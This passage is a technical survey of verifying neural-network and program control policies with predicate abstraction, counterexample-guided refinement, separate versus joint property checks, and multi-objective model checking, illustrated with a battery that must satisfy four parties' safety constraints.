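- for the residents, whether it ever orders a discharge when the next hour is night;
- for the grid company, whether it ever orders charging when the load is above 70, since the load could then pass 80 within the hour.

### ReLU and the relaxed queries

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through an activation function. Vinzent and colleagues use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The solver therefore has two linear cases to consider for each neuron. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 128 neurons, which gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, combinations of cases.

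Fixing the group removes many of the solver's choices. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, charge − 49), its output is always positive when the charge is at least 50 and always 0 when the charge is between 40 and 49. The solver has to check both cases only if a group contains both kinds of charge, so narrower groups tend to make queries easier.

Vinzent and colleagues also avoid the exact query when an easier one is enough. Their tool first checks, without the network, whether the rules permit the move. If they do, it lets whole-number variables take fractional values so that it can use Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks. If the network chooses the action in none of the resulting states, which include all the whole-number ones, the abstraction needs no transition.

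Marabou sometimes finds a state that cannot exist, such as one with a charge of 44.5. The tool then reruns the query with the charge at most 44 and with the charge at least 45, and keeps splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or has ruled out every branch. This *branch and bound* search gives the exact answer without needing a general-purpose solver to handle the network.

### The first experiments

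The 2022 experiments used four planning problems. In Racetrack, a car must not hit a wall. In Blocksworld, the policy must not put too many blocks on the table. In a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, some tiles must stay out of certain positions. In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. For each instance, Vinzent and colleagues trained three networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

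The experiments used hand-chosen predicates, all of the form "this variable is at least this number", and added more until the abstraction separated every state. With the general-purpose solver Z3 alone, the method almost never finished. With Marabou and branch and bound, it proved the Blocksworld policies safe once the predicates covered everything except the costs of moves. In the puzzle, it proved safety from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates separated every state, and by then the abstraction no longer simplified anything.

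They compared this with two simpler methods. Listing every state the policy can reach took less than a second in Racetrack but ran out of memory on everything else. *Bounded model checking* uses the solver to search for a violation within a fixed number of steps, and the formula needs another copy of the network for each step. It found some violations of one to three steps, but outside Racetrack it never got beyond seven steps in 12 hours.

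The running time was often lowest for a medium number of predicates, because having few makes the groups broad and the network queries hard, while having many creates too many groups. With enough predicates, verifying the system with its network could even be faster than ordinary predicate abstraction that ignored the policy, because the network rules out many moves, leaving fewer groups reachable.

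In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) considered the method limited in where it can be applied. It needs the network's weights and a formal model of the problem, most of its optimisations work only for ReLU activations, and people had to supply the predicates.

### False alarms caused by the network

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, removed the need for hand-picked predicates by adding counterexample-guided refinement. This requires handling a new kind of false alarm, in which the rules permit every move on the counterexample path but at least one is a move the network would not choose.

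Suppose the battery starts at 60, so its charge is always a multiple of 10, and the network wrongly orders a discharge at 45. The real battery never reaches 45, so the flaw is harmless. After a few rounds, the abstraction has a group for charges of 40 to 49, and the network orders a discharge somewhere in that group. The checker reports a path from 60 to 50, 40 and 30. The rules allow all three discharges, but when the tool runs the network on each state, it finds that the network does not order a discharge at 40.

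The tool has two ways to refine the abstraction:

- *Concretization exclusion* separates the state where the network disagreed from all others, here by adding boundaries just below and just above 40, and likewise for the hour and the load.
- *Witness splitting* looks at a state in the same group where the network does choose the action, here 45, and adds a predicate that separates the two, "charge is below 45".

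In both cases, the tool also traces the new predicates back along the path. With witness splitting, this gives a limit of 55 one step earlier and 65 two steps earlier. Further rounds are needed for paths on which the battery charges first.

Replay takes little compute because it tests one candidate path and runs the network only on that path's states. An exact test of all candidates would need a copy of the network for every step. Replay can miss a real violation in a given round, but Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still reaches the right answer after finitely many rounds, since the state space is finite.

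They tested the loop on the same problems except Racetrack, plus a smaller Blocksworld instance, for a total of 27 combinations of problem and network. These are the results for witness splitting, with the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The easiest proof, for four blocks and the smallest network, took 8.6 seconds. The proof for the puzzle and a network with 64 neurons per layer took almost 12 hours and ended with 128 predicates. The baseline was nuXmv, an established model checker, with the network written out in its input language. None of its six methods proved any policy safe, but at least one of them identified each of the six unsafe policies as unsafe, in three cases faster than the new tool.

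Searching first among the abstract states that look closest to a violation gave the largest speedup. Without this, the tool solved seven fewer instances. Vinzent and colleagues put the current limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions.

### Later versions

The networks in these experiments could choose an action that the rules did not permit, which ended the run, so a policy could count as safe because it got stuck. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) restricts the choice to permitted actions, as is common in planning. The solver then has to consider, for every rival action, whether it scores lower or is not permitted. On the smallest Blocksworld instance, verification took 5 seconds without the restriction, 8,550 seconds with a direct encoding of it, and 17 seconds with an improved encoding. One puzzle network that had passed as safe turned out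 to be unsafe. On larger Blocksworld instances the restriction still added substantial solving time, and the tool solved four fewer instances than before.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to systems in which an action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. The tool finds bounds on the highest probability of failure over all starting states and all choices that the model leaves open. It finished on 16 of 32 instances. For ten of these it established only that the policy can fail with a probability of at least 95%, and for the other six it found ranges such as 17% to 19%. Other probabilistic model checkers, with the network translated into their input languages, finished on one instance between them. The networks still had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons.

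The method also works for policies that are not neural networks, as long as a solver can decide whether the policy chooses a given action in at least one state of a group. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* replaces Marabou with Veritas, a tool for models made of many decision trees.

### Shrinking the network

Predicates shrink the world model but not the network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) shrinks the network by merging its neurons. It considers requirements of the form "the output never exceeds c", and many other requirements can be put in this form by adding a few neurons. If the smaller network's output is at least as large as the original's for every input, a proof that the smaller network meets the requirement also holds for the original.

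The method first splits neurons until each one's outgoing weights all have the same sign and raising its value always moves the output in the same direction. This can make the network up to four times larger. Two neurons in the same layer can then be merged safely if they match in both sign and direction. If raising them raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights from each input, and its outgoing weights are the sums of the original neurons' outgoing weights.

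Suppose a network has two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and its output is

max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) + max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂).

Merging the two neurons gives 2 × max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂). The original network's largest output is 3, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the merged network's is 4, at the same point. The merged network is enough to prove that the original's output never exceeds 5. For a limit of 3.5, it produces a counterexample at that point, but the original returns 3 there, so the counterexample is spurious and the method splits the merged neuron back into two. In a larger network, the method splits off the original neuron whose weights and value differ most from those of the merged neuron that represents it. In the worst case, this restores the original network.

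Elboher and colleagues tested this on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. The table compares Marabou with and without merging, under a limit of 20 hours per query. The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved.

| Queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time alone | Median time with merging |
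|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on ACAS Xu properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on small changes to the input | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Merging made typical queries much faster to solve, but in the second set it failed on many queries that Marabou could solve without it. The merged networks used to settle the first set averaged 385 nodes, more than the original 310 (counting inputs and outputs), because the initial splitting added nodes. In the second set they averaged 104.

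These questions are about single decisions, like the queries in policy predicate abstraction, so merging might speed up those queries. Vinzent and colleagues suggest improving their tool with other methods of network analysis. A merged network overestimates one output, so one built for questions about discharging will not work for questions about charging. The hospital and the residents both object to discharging and could start from the same merged network, but the fire officer and the grid company would need a different one.

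### More parties, more queries

Every query contains the whole network, whichever party it serves. The battery's four parties needed only four network queries when the verifier grouped states just before each decision. The shared 60-group model, which includes the pending order in the state, would need 252 if the network made the same decisions as the battery's rules. The verifier would have to test 1,080 pairs of groups in that model, and the physical rules alone would exclude 828. The hospital's own six-group model would need ten network queries.

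A new party's predicate adds groups, but it may also make each query easier by narrowing the inputs. A predicate about something the network does not read, such as whether the power line is under repair, does not narrow them.

Each of the 27 instances in the 2023 experiments had only one unsafe condition, so they do not show how the method performs with many parties. If the limit of about 80 predicates applied to a shared model, and each party's proof needed four predicates of its own, twenty parties would reach the limit.

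The networks are also small. The largest in the experiments with predicates has 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers, plus those for the inputs and outputs. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. GPT-3 also multiplies computed values by one another, which the linear cases of a ReLU network do not cover. Small controllers for a single device are much closer to what these methods can handle. The ACAS Xu networks have only about twice as many hidden neurons as the largest planning networks, although Elboher and colleagues verified single decisions, not whole flights.

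## A separate abstraction for each constraint

Vinzent and colleagues put their tool's limit at about 80 predicates. Twenty parties with four predicates each would reach it, but a verifier could build a separate four-predicate model for each party. Four independent predicates give at most 16 groups, so the twenty models would have at most 320 groups in total, while 80 independent predicates have about 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations. For a fixed policy and safety properties, the twenty separate proofs together prove everything the parties asked for.

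### Why separate proofs add up

Let R be the set of all runs that the world model allows under the policy, and let Bᵢ be the set of runs that violate constraint i. The policy meets constraint i exactly when R and Bᵢ share no run. It meets all k constraints exactly when R shares no run with the union B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ, because the union contains exactly the runs that violate at least one constraint.

Suppose the verifier builds a sound abstraction Aᵢ for each constraint. If no run of Aᵢ reaches a violating group, then R contains no run from Bᵢ, by the preservation theorem. This conclusion is about the original model and does not refer to the groups in Aᵢ, so the verifier can combine the k conclusions without overlaying the groupings, even if no two abstractions use the same groups.

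The proofs must all concern the same world model, the same policy and the same starting states. If the hospital's verifier assumes that a discharge removes 10 units and the fire officer's verifier assumes that it removes 8, there is no single model for which both have proved their constraint. A change to the policy also invalidates every proof at once. But a party that joins late or rewrites its constraint needs only one new proof, and the others stand. (The argument breaks down if the policy is still open, and for some requirements that are not safety properties.)

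The table below shows the four separate models for the battery. The last column counts the solver queries needed to test each reachable group against every possible target.

| Model | What it distinguishes | Groups | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | charge below 40, 40 to 49, 50 or more; discharge pending or not | 6 | 18 |
| Fire officer | charge up to 80, 81 to 90, above 90; order to charge pending or not | 6 | 18 |
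| Residents | day or night; discharge pending or not | 4 | 12 |
| Grid company | load up to 80 or above; order to charge pending or not | 4 | 12 |
| One shared model | everything above | 60 | 1,080 |

The four small models have 20 groups in total and take 60 queries. If each one distinguished all three possible orders, they would have 9, 9, 6 and 6 groups, or 30 in total, which is still half the size of the shared model.

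The difference grows quickly when each party adds its own variable. If ten parties each need three bands on a different variable, their separate models have 30 groups in total, while a shared model has 59,049. Testing every pair of groups within a model takes 90 queries for the ten separate models and about 3.5 billion for the shared one.

Separate models offer little or no advantage when the parties' constraints are on the same variable. Twenty different limits on the charge divide it into 21 bands in a shared model, while twenty separate models with two groups each have 40 groups in total. When the verifier abstracts just before each decision, the battery's four parties can share a model with three groups, while separate models would have six groups in total.

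### Using the other constraints as assumptions

A separate proof can still rely on the other parties' constraints. Suppose charging while the load exceeds 80 trips a switch, which cuts the neighbourhood off from the grid and drains 30 units from the battery within the hour. The hospital's constraint would then depend on the load, because a trip at charge 60 would leave only 30. But the grid company already forbids charging at that load. If the hospital's verifier may assume this constraint holds, it can ignore the switch and leave the load out of its model.

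*Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)* (2017) develops this idea for hardware, where engineers sometimes write thousands of properties for one design. In its method, JA-verification, the verifier proves each property while assuming that all the others hold, whether or not they do.

This is sound, although it looks circular because the hospital relies on the grid company's constraint and the grid company may rely on the hospital's. Suppose some run violates a constraint, and take the first state where any constraint fails. Every constraint held before that state, so all the assumptions were true until then. The constraint that fails there therefore fails under the assumptions too, and its proof cannot have succeeded. So if every proof succeeds under the assumptions, every constraint holds without them.

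The proofs depend on each other, though. If the grid company's proof fails, the hospital's proof shows only that the charge stays at 40 or more until some other constraint breaks.

### Leaving out variables

A verifier also has to decide which parts of the world model each separate abstraction needs. The oldest method is to compute the constraint's *cone of influence*. The verifier starts with the variables the constraint mentions, adds every variable that helps determine their next values, and repeats this until there are no more to add. Variables outside the cone cannot affect the constraint, so the verifier can delete them without changing the result.

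The method removes no variables from the battery model. For the hospital's constraint, it starts with the charge, whose next value depends on the pending order. The policy chooses the order from the hour, the charge and the load, so all four variables are in the cone. Every party's constraint involves either the charge or the order, so all four parties have the same cone. If the world model also recorded whether the street lamps were on, the cone would exclude that variable for every party, provided neither the policy nor the load depended on it.

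*Slicing* applies the same idea to the text of a program. It works backwards from the statement that checks the constraint and keeps only the statements that can affect the values it uses or whether it runs. Because slicing accounts for the order of statements, it can drop an assignment that a later one always overwrites. For the residents, a slice of the battery's program keeps the rule for discharging, which reads the hour and the charge. It also keeps the load, because the charge depends on earlier orders to charge, which depend on the load.

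Both methods use only information about which variables occur where. Kurshan's *localization reduction* can remove more because it gives up exactness. It also leaves out variables inside the cone and lets each take any value at every step, so the smaller model is still sound but can produce false alarms. It adds variables only after a false alarm.

For the residents, the verifier can keep the 24 hours and three orders and leave the charge and the load free. The policy never orders a discharge for a night hour, whatever the charge and the load are, so the proof succeeds with 72 states. For the hospital, the verifier can keep the charge and the order and leave the hour and the load free, which gives 303 states. The fire officer's model also has 303 states, as does the grid company's model, which keeps the load and the order. Without any predicates, the four models have 981 states in total,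 compared with 734,472 in the original. Predicates then reduce the 981 states to the 20 groups in the table.

Some world models label events, such as "a discharge starts" or "the meter reports", instead of states. If a constraint mentions only a few events, a verifier can give all the others the same silent label and then merge states that differ only by silent steps. Mateescu and Wijs worked out in 2014 which events a verifier can hide in this way for a given formula. For the residents' constraint, it could hide every meter report. If a constraint requires something to happen eventually, the merging must not conceal an endless loop of silent steps.

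### Policies that read every input

The cone of influence helps most when each part of a system reads only a few variables. A learned policy usually reads all its inputs, and each input can affect each of its scores. If ten parties have limits on ten variables and one neural network reads all ten, every party's cone contains all ten. The verifier would then have to check ten copies of the full model instead of one. Slicing has the same problem, since every order the network issues depends on every input.

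Methods that analyze the network's behavior can still remove variables. If the solver finds that the network never orders a discharge at a charge of 40 to 49, then the hour and the load don't matter to the hospital's constraint, even though the network takes them as inputs, and a model of the charge alone is enough.

However, nothing in training guarantees this. Suppose the world model also records the season, and the load exceeds 90 only in winter. Suppose also that the network never discharges below a charge of 50, except when the load exceeds 90 in summer. This flaw is harmless because that combination never occurs. But the hospital's verifier lets the load and the season take any value, so it reports a false alarm. To remove the alarm, the verifier has to add the predicates "load exceeds 90" and "it is winter". Neither is in the hospital's vocabulary, and together they can make its model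 up to four times as large. The size of a separate model therefore depends on how regular the policy is as well as on what the party asks for.

### How little detail single questions need

Program analysis provides evidence on the gap between what might matter to a question and what does. Liang, Tripp and Naik (2011), in *Learning Minimal Abstractions*, studied a tool that looks for data races in Java programs. A data race occurs when two threads access the same data at the same time and at least one changes it. Each question for the tool is whether two particular places in the program can race.

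The tool can treat all objects created at one site as a single object, or distinguish them by the context in which the program created them. Distinguishing them is more precise but can take far more computation. Liang and colleagues looked for a smallest set of sites where distinguishing objects was enough to settle every question the tool could settle by distinguishing them at all sites. They compared this set with the result of a method that, much like a cone of influence, traces dependencies and adds detail wherever it could affect an unsettled question.

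| Program | Questions | Sites | Detailed sites by tracing dependencies | Detailed sites that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawler | 1,013 | 1,580 | 906 | 37 |
| Website downloader | 2,540 | 2,584 | 1,768 | 48 |
| Text search tool | 10,499 | 2,873 | 2,085 | 56 |

Across all the experiments, tracing dependencies added detail to between 18% and 88% of the possible sites, although adding it to 0.4% to 2.3% was enough. For the web crawler, more than 80% of the questions needed detail at only one site, and the hardest needed it at nine.

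The web crawler's 1,013 questions together needed only 37 sites, about four times as many as the hardest question alone. The questions fell into 43 groups, and those in each group shared the same smallest set of sites. Questions about one program may overlap more than the demands of independent parties would.

To find these sets, Liang and colleagues start with full detail everywhere and remove it from a random selection of sites. If the tool still settles the question, they keep the smaller set and try again. The speed of the search depends on how many sites they drop at a time. For a question that needs nine sites, dropping about a tenth of the sites each time leaves all nine in place with a probability of about 37%. By their bound, the search then takes at most about 190 runs of the tool on average for 1,580 sites, compared with 1,580 runs for testing the sites one by one. But the search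 has to begin with the most detailed model, so it can't be used on a world model that is too large to check directly.

Zhang, Naik and Yang's *Finding Optimum Abstractions in Parametric Dataflow Analysis* (2013) instead starts from the coarsest model. When a check fails, the method works backwards along the failed path to find every other abstraction that would fail for the same reason, and rules them out. In the paper's small example, a program creates a file object and gives it the names x and y, and sometimes also z. It opens the file through x and closes it through y. To prove that the file ends up closed, the analysis can track any combination of the three names. It first tracks no names and fails, and from this failure the method works out that every abstraction without x fails. Tracking x alone also fails, which shows that y is needed too. Tracking x and y succeeds, so the method never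 has to consider z.

The method was tested on seven Java programs with two kinds of question, one of which was whether only a single thread can reach an object. For the largest program, 7,995 such questions had a proof, and 5,436 of them (68%) needed detail at only one site. The most sites any question needed, in any program, was 96. With full detail at every site, the analysis ran out of memory even on the smallest program, so this tool could answer these questions only with separate abstractions.

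The other kind of question, about an object's state, required tracking more names, from an average of about 2 in the smallest program to 50 in the largest.

The smallest abstractions also varied between questions, with 890 different ones across the 7,995 questions. For both kinds of question, about ten or fewer questions shared an abstraction on average.

These small numbers cover only the questions that the analysis could prove with some choice of detail. Averaged across programs, these were 38% of the questions about threads and 25% of the questions about states, which Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made hard. For most of the remaining questions, the method showed that no choice of detail would work. That result could also be useful to a party, because it means that adding more predicates of the kind already tried won't help.

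### Fourteen rules for Linux modules

These studies measure how much detail a question needs, but not whether separate checks take less time than a joint one. A joint check can save time because the verifier reads the system once and can use the same abstract states for several constraints. *On-the-Fly Decomposition of Specifications in Software Model Checking* (Apel, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches on Linux kernel modules, mostly code that lets the kernel work with a particular device or service.

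The study used 14 safety properties, each a rule for using the kernel's functions, such as that a module must release every USB device it has reserved. Its tool, CPAchecker, combines predicate abstraction, large blocks, lazy abstraction and counterexample-guided refinement. A monitor for each rule runs alongside the program, and the tool can switch monitors on and off during a check.

One module, which operates a family of Siemens telephone devices, shows how badly a joint check can go. Five of the rules were involved. Three of them cause the trouble:

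- the device rule, that the module must release each USB device it reserves;
- the lock rule, that it must use a particular flag when it allocates memory while holding a certain kind of lock;
- the request rule, that it must free each USB request it has allocated.

| Rules | Time separately | Time together | Refinements separately | Refinements together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device and lock | 128 s | 180 s | 80 | 100 |
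| Device and request | 135 s | 230 s | 80 | 65 |
| Lock and request | 43 s | 48 s | 10 | 23 |
| All three | 153 s | 3,200 s | 85 | 113 |
| All five except device | 64 s | 63 s | 12 | 27 |
| All five | 174 s | stopped after 1.5 hours | 87 | – |

Verifying any two of the three rules together takes only moderately longer than verifying them separately, but verifying all three together takes 21 times as long, a jump that could not be seen in the results for pairs. The number of refinements rises by only a third, so most of the extra time must come from larger or harder abstractions.

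A later thesis on the same tool, Dahlberg's *Assessing the Scope of Safety Properties* (2017), describes a likely cause. Its example is a program that may open a file and later may allocate memory. When no rule depends on these choices, the verifier can merge the two branches after each one. A rule that every open file must be closed keeps the first two branches separate until the program closes the file. A rule that the program must free its memory then splits each of those branches in two. Checked separately, each rule produces two branches, but together they produce four, and further rules can keep doubling the number.

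Grouping some of the five rules helped a little. Checking the device rule and the lock rule each on its own and the other three together took 153 seconds, compared with 174 seconds for checking all five separately. The device rule accounted for 110 seconds in both cases.

### Faster on average, slower in total

Apel and colleagues then randomly selected 250 modules to which at least two rules apply. They allowed 15 minutes for each rule in the separate checks and 3.5 hours for each module in the joint check, so both had the same total time. The separate checks settled 3,394 of the 3,500 module-rule combinations and found 97 violations.

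The joint check was faster for 199 of the 250 modules, and the average speedup was 5.2. Yet total analysis time rose from 53 hours to 97. The joint check also failed to settle 196 combinations that the separate checks had settled, although it settled five that they had not.

These figures are compatible because the average counts every module equally, however long it takes. Suppose one module falls from 50 seconds to 5, a speedup of 10, and another rises from one hour to 3.5 hours, a speedup of 0.29. The average speedup is 5.1, but the total time has more than tripled. The same thing happened on a larger scale:

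| Modules | Separate checks | Joint check |
|---|---|---|
| 199 that the joint check handled better | about 17 hours | about 3 hours |
| 51 "hard" ones | 36 hours | 94 hours |

Fourteen modules used up their whole 3.5 hours without a single result, which accounts for about 49 hours of the joint check's total.

Most of the 14 rules were also irrelevant to most of the modules. A rule is relevant to a module if some statement there can change the state of the rule's monitor, and only 656 of the 3,500 rule-module pairs met this condition, an average of 2.6 rules per module. A separate check of an irrelevant rule still explores the whole module, so a joint check avoids a lot of repeated work and adds almost none. Apel and colleagues warn that adding irrelevant properties can inflate the speedup. When several parties bring constraints to a world model, most of the constraints will probably be relevant,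 so a joint check would save less work.

### Starting together and separating later

A verifier can start by checking all the rules together and change its approach partway through. Apel and colleagues tested four strategies that stop the joint check after 15 minutes and then deal with the remaining rules. The first checks them one by one. The second does the same, but also drops a rule from the joint check early if that rule has caused at least ten refinements and at least twice as many as any other. The third checks the rules that have not yet proved relevant as a group, and the relevant ones separately. The fourth combines the second and third.

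| Strategy | Number of runs | Total analysis time | Results lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule separately | 3,500 | 53 hours | – |
| Everything together | 250 | 97 hours | 196 |
| Together, then one by one | 790 | 53 hours | 17 |
| The same, dropping costly rules early | 724 | 56 hours | 13 |
| Together, then irrelevant rules together and relevant ones separately | 403 | 33 hours | 17 |
| The same, dropping costly rules early | 453 | 33 hours | 16 |

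The five strategies that begin with a joint check all had an average speedup of 5.1 or 5.2, but their total times ranged from 33 to 97 hours. Total time is therefore a much better guide to how much computation a strategy needs.

Checking the rules together at first and then separating them avoided nearly all the losses, but it saved time overall only when the verifier treated irrelevant rules specially. Dropping computationally demanding rules early made little difference on the whole set, but on the 51 hard modules it cut the combined strategy's time from 27 hours to 24. Separate checks took 36 hours on those modules.

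The strategies build the abstract states from scratch for every new group of rules, which Apel and colleagues consider wasteful. Reusing the states might reduce the computation needed for separation, but they left that for later work.

They also ran the combined strategy on all 4,336 modules they had prepared. Including the time to start the tool and read the program, the total fell from 400 hours to 130, with an average speedup of 8.0 and 112 lost results. This saving was proportionally larger than for the 250 modules, where the corresponding total fell from 60 hours to 25. However, none of the rules is relevant in 2,347 of the 4,336 modules, and a joint check has the greatest possible advantage in such modules.

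Whatever the strategy, each rule needs its own verdict, so the verifier cannot stop at the first violation. SoSy-Lab's *On-The-Fly Decomposition of Specifications in Software Model Checking*, the replication package for the study, includes a sample run on the module for the Siemens devices. In that run, the tool reports a violation of the request rule and then proves two other rules. Separate verdicts are useful to parties with separate interests because each party learns whether its own constraint holds.

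### Predicting which constraints to combine

A verifier could avoid failed joint checks if it knew beforehand which constraints interfere with each other. Dahlberg used the same 250 modules to test whether the amount of overlap between the parts of a program that two proofs need could help predict this interference. He calls the part needed to prove a property the scope of that property.

In the 482 cases where a relevant rule held, the median scope covered 3.6% of the functions the tool visited. Medians for individual rules ranged from 2.3% to about 31%. Dahlberg then checked 324 pairs of rules, all on modules the tool had already proved safe. The two scopes shared any functions in only 86 pairs. Only 19 pairs produced noticeably more abstract states in the joint check than in the larger of the two separate checks.

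Overlap did not predict the speedup. Pairs of rules with large overlaps were usually still faster to check together, by about as much as pairs with no overlap. These pairs exclude the modules that the tool could not handle even with one rule at a time, and the Siemens module became very slow only when a third rule was added, so good results for pairs do not show that twenty constraints can share a model.

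Hardware verification also requires choosing groups, and researchers still propose new ways to do it. *MPBMC* (2026) clusters a design's properties for joint bounded model checking, using precomputed information about the design. The planned next step is to adjust the clusters during a run based on statistics from the verifier, much as Apel and colleagues' strategies react to the number of refinements.

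How small the scopes are also depends on the kind of program. Dahlberg measured scopes in a second collection of programs, from a competition for software verifiers. Among its Linux drivers, the median property needed 7.7% of the visited functions and 0.4% of the relevant variables. In a category of small programs with complicated control flow, it needed 85.7% of the functions and 41% of the variables. The 85.7% is high partly because many of these programs have only a handful of functions. But a world model in which every variable affects the others within a few steps may be more like these programs than like a driver, in which case separate abstractions would leave out less.

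## Requirements that need one shared model

A separate abstraction for each party is enough when the policy is fixed and each party requires only that its own constraint always holds. Separate abstractions may not be enough when a requirement combines two parties' predicates, when it limits the probability that any party's constraint is violated, or when someone still has to find a policy that satisfies every party. When they are not enough, the verifier needs a model that covers several parties or must accept a weaker guarantee.

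### Formulas that mix two parties' predicates

Suppose the hospital agrees that the charge may fall below 40 while the load exceeds 80, because the battery is then relieving the power line. The new constraint is that in every hour the charge is at least 40 or the load exceeds 80. A model of the charge alone can show that it sometimes falls below 40, and a model of the load alone can show that it is sometimes 80 or less. Neither can show whether both happen in the same hour, so the verifier needs a model with both predicates.

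A verifier can check the parts of an "and" separately, but in general it has to check an "or" against one shared model, which needs to cover only the parties that the requirement mentions. If ten "or" agreements each link two of twenty parties, ten small models are enough. An agreement that at most three of the twenty constraints may fail in the same hour is much more demanding. It refers to every party's predicates, so the shared model has to cover all twenty parties.

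### The chance that any constraint fails

Constraints checked against a probabilistic world model usually allow some risk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification could require several inequalities to hold together, each limiting the chance of reaching certain states. If each inequality concerns one party and the policy is fixed, the verifier can still check them separately.

A regulator might instead require no more than a 1% chance that at least one party's constraint fails. Separate models do not determine that chance. In the earlier example, each party's own risk was the same from states s and t, but the chance of at least one failure differed.

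Separate models do give an upper limit, through *Boole's inequality*. If Fᵢ is the event that constraint i fails, then

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₖ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₖ).

The sum counts a run once for every constraint it breaks, while the left side counts it only once. If separate models show that each of four constraints fails with probability at most 0.25%, the probability that any of them fails is at most 1%. The regulator can also divide the 1% unevenly, for example 0.7% for the hospital and 0.1% for each of the other three.

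The inequality holds however the failures are related, but its accuracy varies. In each row of this table, every party's risk is exactly 0.25%.

| How the four failures are related | True chance that any constraint fails | Boole's limit |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same run | 1% | 1% |
| They are independent | 0.996% | 1% |
| They always happen together | 0.25% | 1% |

The chance that several things fail together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a calculation for two redundant components that each fail with a probability of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, both components fail with a probability of at most 1/n². With a risk of 0.25% each, that is 0.000625%. If a single fault disables both, the chance is 0.25%, 400 times as high. To justify the smaller figure, the verifier needs a model that covers both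 components.

Boole's limit can overstate the joint risk by a factor of up to the number of parties. Suppose twenty parties split the 1% equally, so each gets 0.05%, and the only danger is a storm with a 0.5% chance of breaking all twenty constraints at once. The joint risk is half of what is permitted, but the twenty separate risks add up to 10%. To pass, the developers would have to cut the risk from the storm to a tenth of its current level, perhaps by leaving the battery idle for much of the winter.

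The limit can also be loose because the world model leaves some choices open. Suppose the neighbours either heat their homes in the evening, which puts the hospital's risk at 0.25% and the grid company's at 0, or charge their cars at night, which swaps the two risks. Each party's separate check has to use the behaviour that is worst for that party, so the two figures add up to 0.5%, even though the joint risk is 0.25% whatever the neighbours do.

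A compromise is to build shared models only for groups of parties whose failures are likely to coincide, and to add up the groups' results. Such a model can be smaller than the common refinement of its parties' vocabularies. It can merge all violating states into one, because the check doesn't depend on whose constraint failed first. But it must still track everything that noticeably affects any of those parties' risks.

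If the regulator instead limits the expected number of broken constraints, separate models work as well as a shared one, provided that the policy is fixed and the model leaves no choices open. The expected number is then exactly the sum of the parties' risks.

### Choosing a policy

In all these cases, the policy is fixed. Proving that one policy satisfies one party and a different policy satisfies the other doesn't show whether a single policy could satisfy both. Suppose the battery loses 10 units every hour it is not charging. Always charging satisfies the hospital's constraint and never charging satisfies the grid company's, but if the load can stay above 80 for a whole day, no policy satisfies both.

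When the model includes probabilities, the question becomes how likely a policy is to achieve each party's goal. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) answer it for *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), in which a controller chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. They mention a server with two clients, each of whom wants a response to every request. Raising the chance of this for one client may lower it for the other.

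Their smallest example has a single decision with three actions.

| Action | Chance of reaching goal 1 | Chance of reaching goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checked separately, goal 1 is achievable with probability 0.6 and goal 2 with probability 0.8, but no policy achieves both probabilities. A policy may also choose at random. For example, choosing a₃ with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.4 achieves goal 1 with probability 0.3 and goal 2 with probability 0.62. The best combinations form the *Pareto curve*, which here runs in straight lines from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8).

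A network that always takes its highest-scoring action, like those in the experiments of Vinzent and colleagues, cannot mix actions in this way. Some requirements also need memory. In an example from Etessami and colleagues, two goals each involve returning to some state again and again, forever, and a policy can give both goals a positive probability only if it uses randomness and memory.

### The linear program

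Suppose party i wants its requirement φᵢ to hold with a probability of at least rᵢ. The method of Etessami and colleagues decides whether some policy satisfies all the parties, and if so constructs one:

1. Run an automaton for each requirement beside the MDP, like the monitors described earlier. This gives a larger MDP, the *product*.
2. For every set R of requirements, find the product states from which some policy satisfies everything in R with probability 1. From these states, add an action that leads to a new end state for R. The problem is now to reach certain end states with certain probabilities.
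3. Solve this problem as a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

The program has one variable for each state and action, the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state. For each state, expected departures minus expected arrivals must equal the probability of starting there. A run that reaches a party's end states stays there, so the chance of reaching them equals the expected number of arrivals. Each party's demand adds one inequality. The algorithm obtains the policy from a solution by dividing each action's variable by the total for its state.

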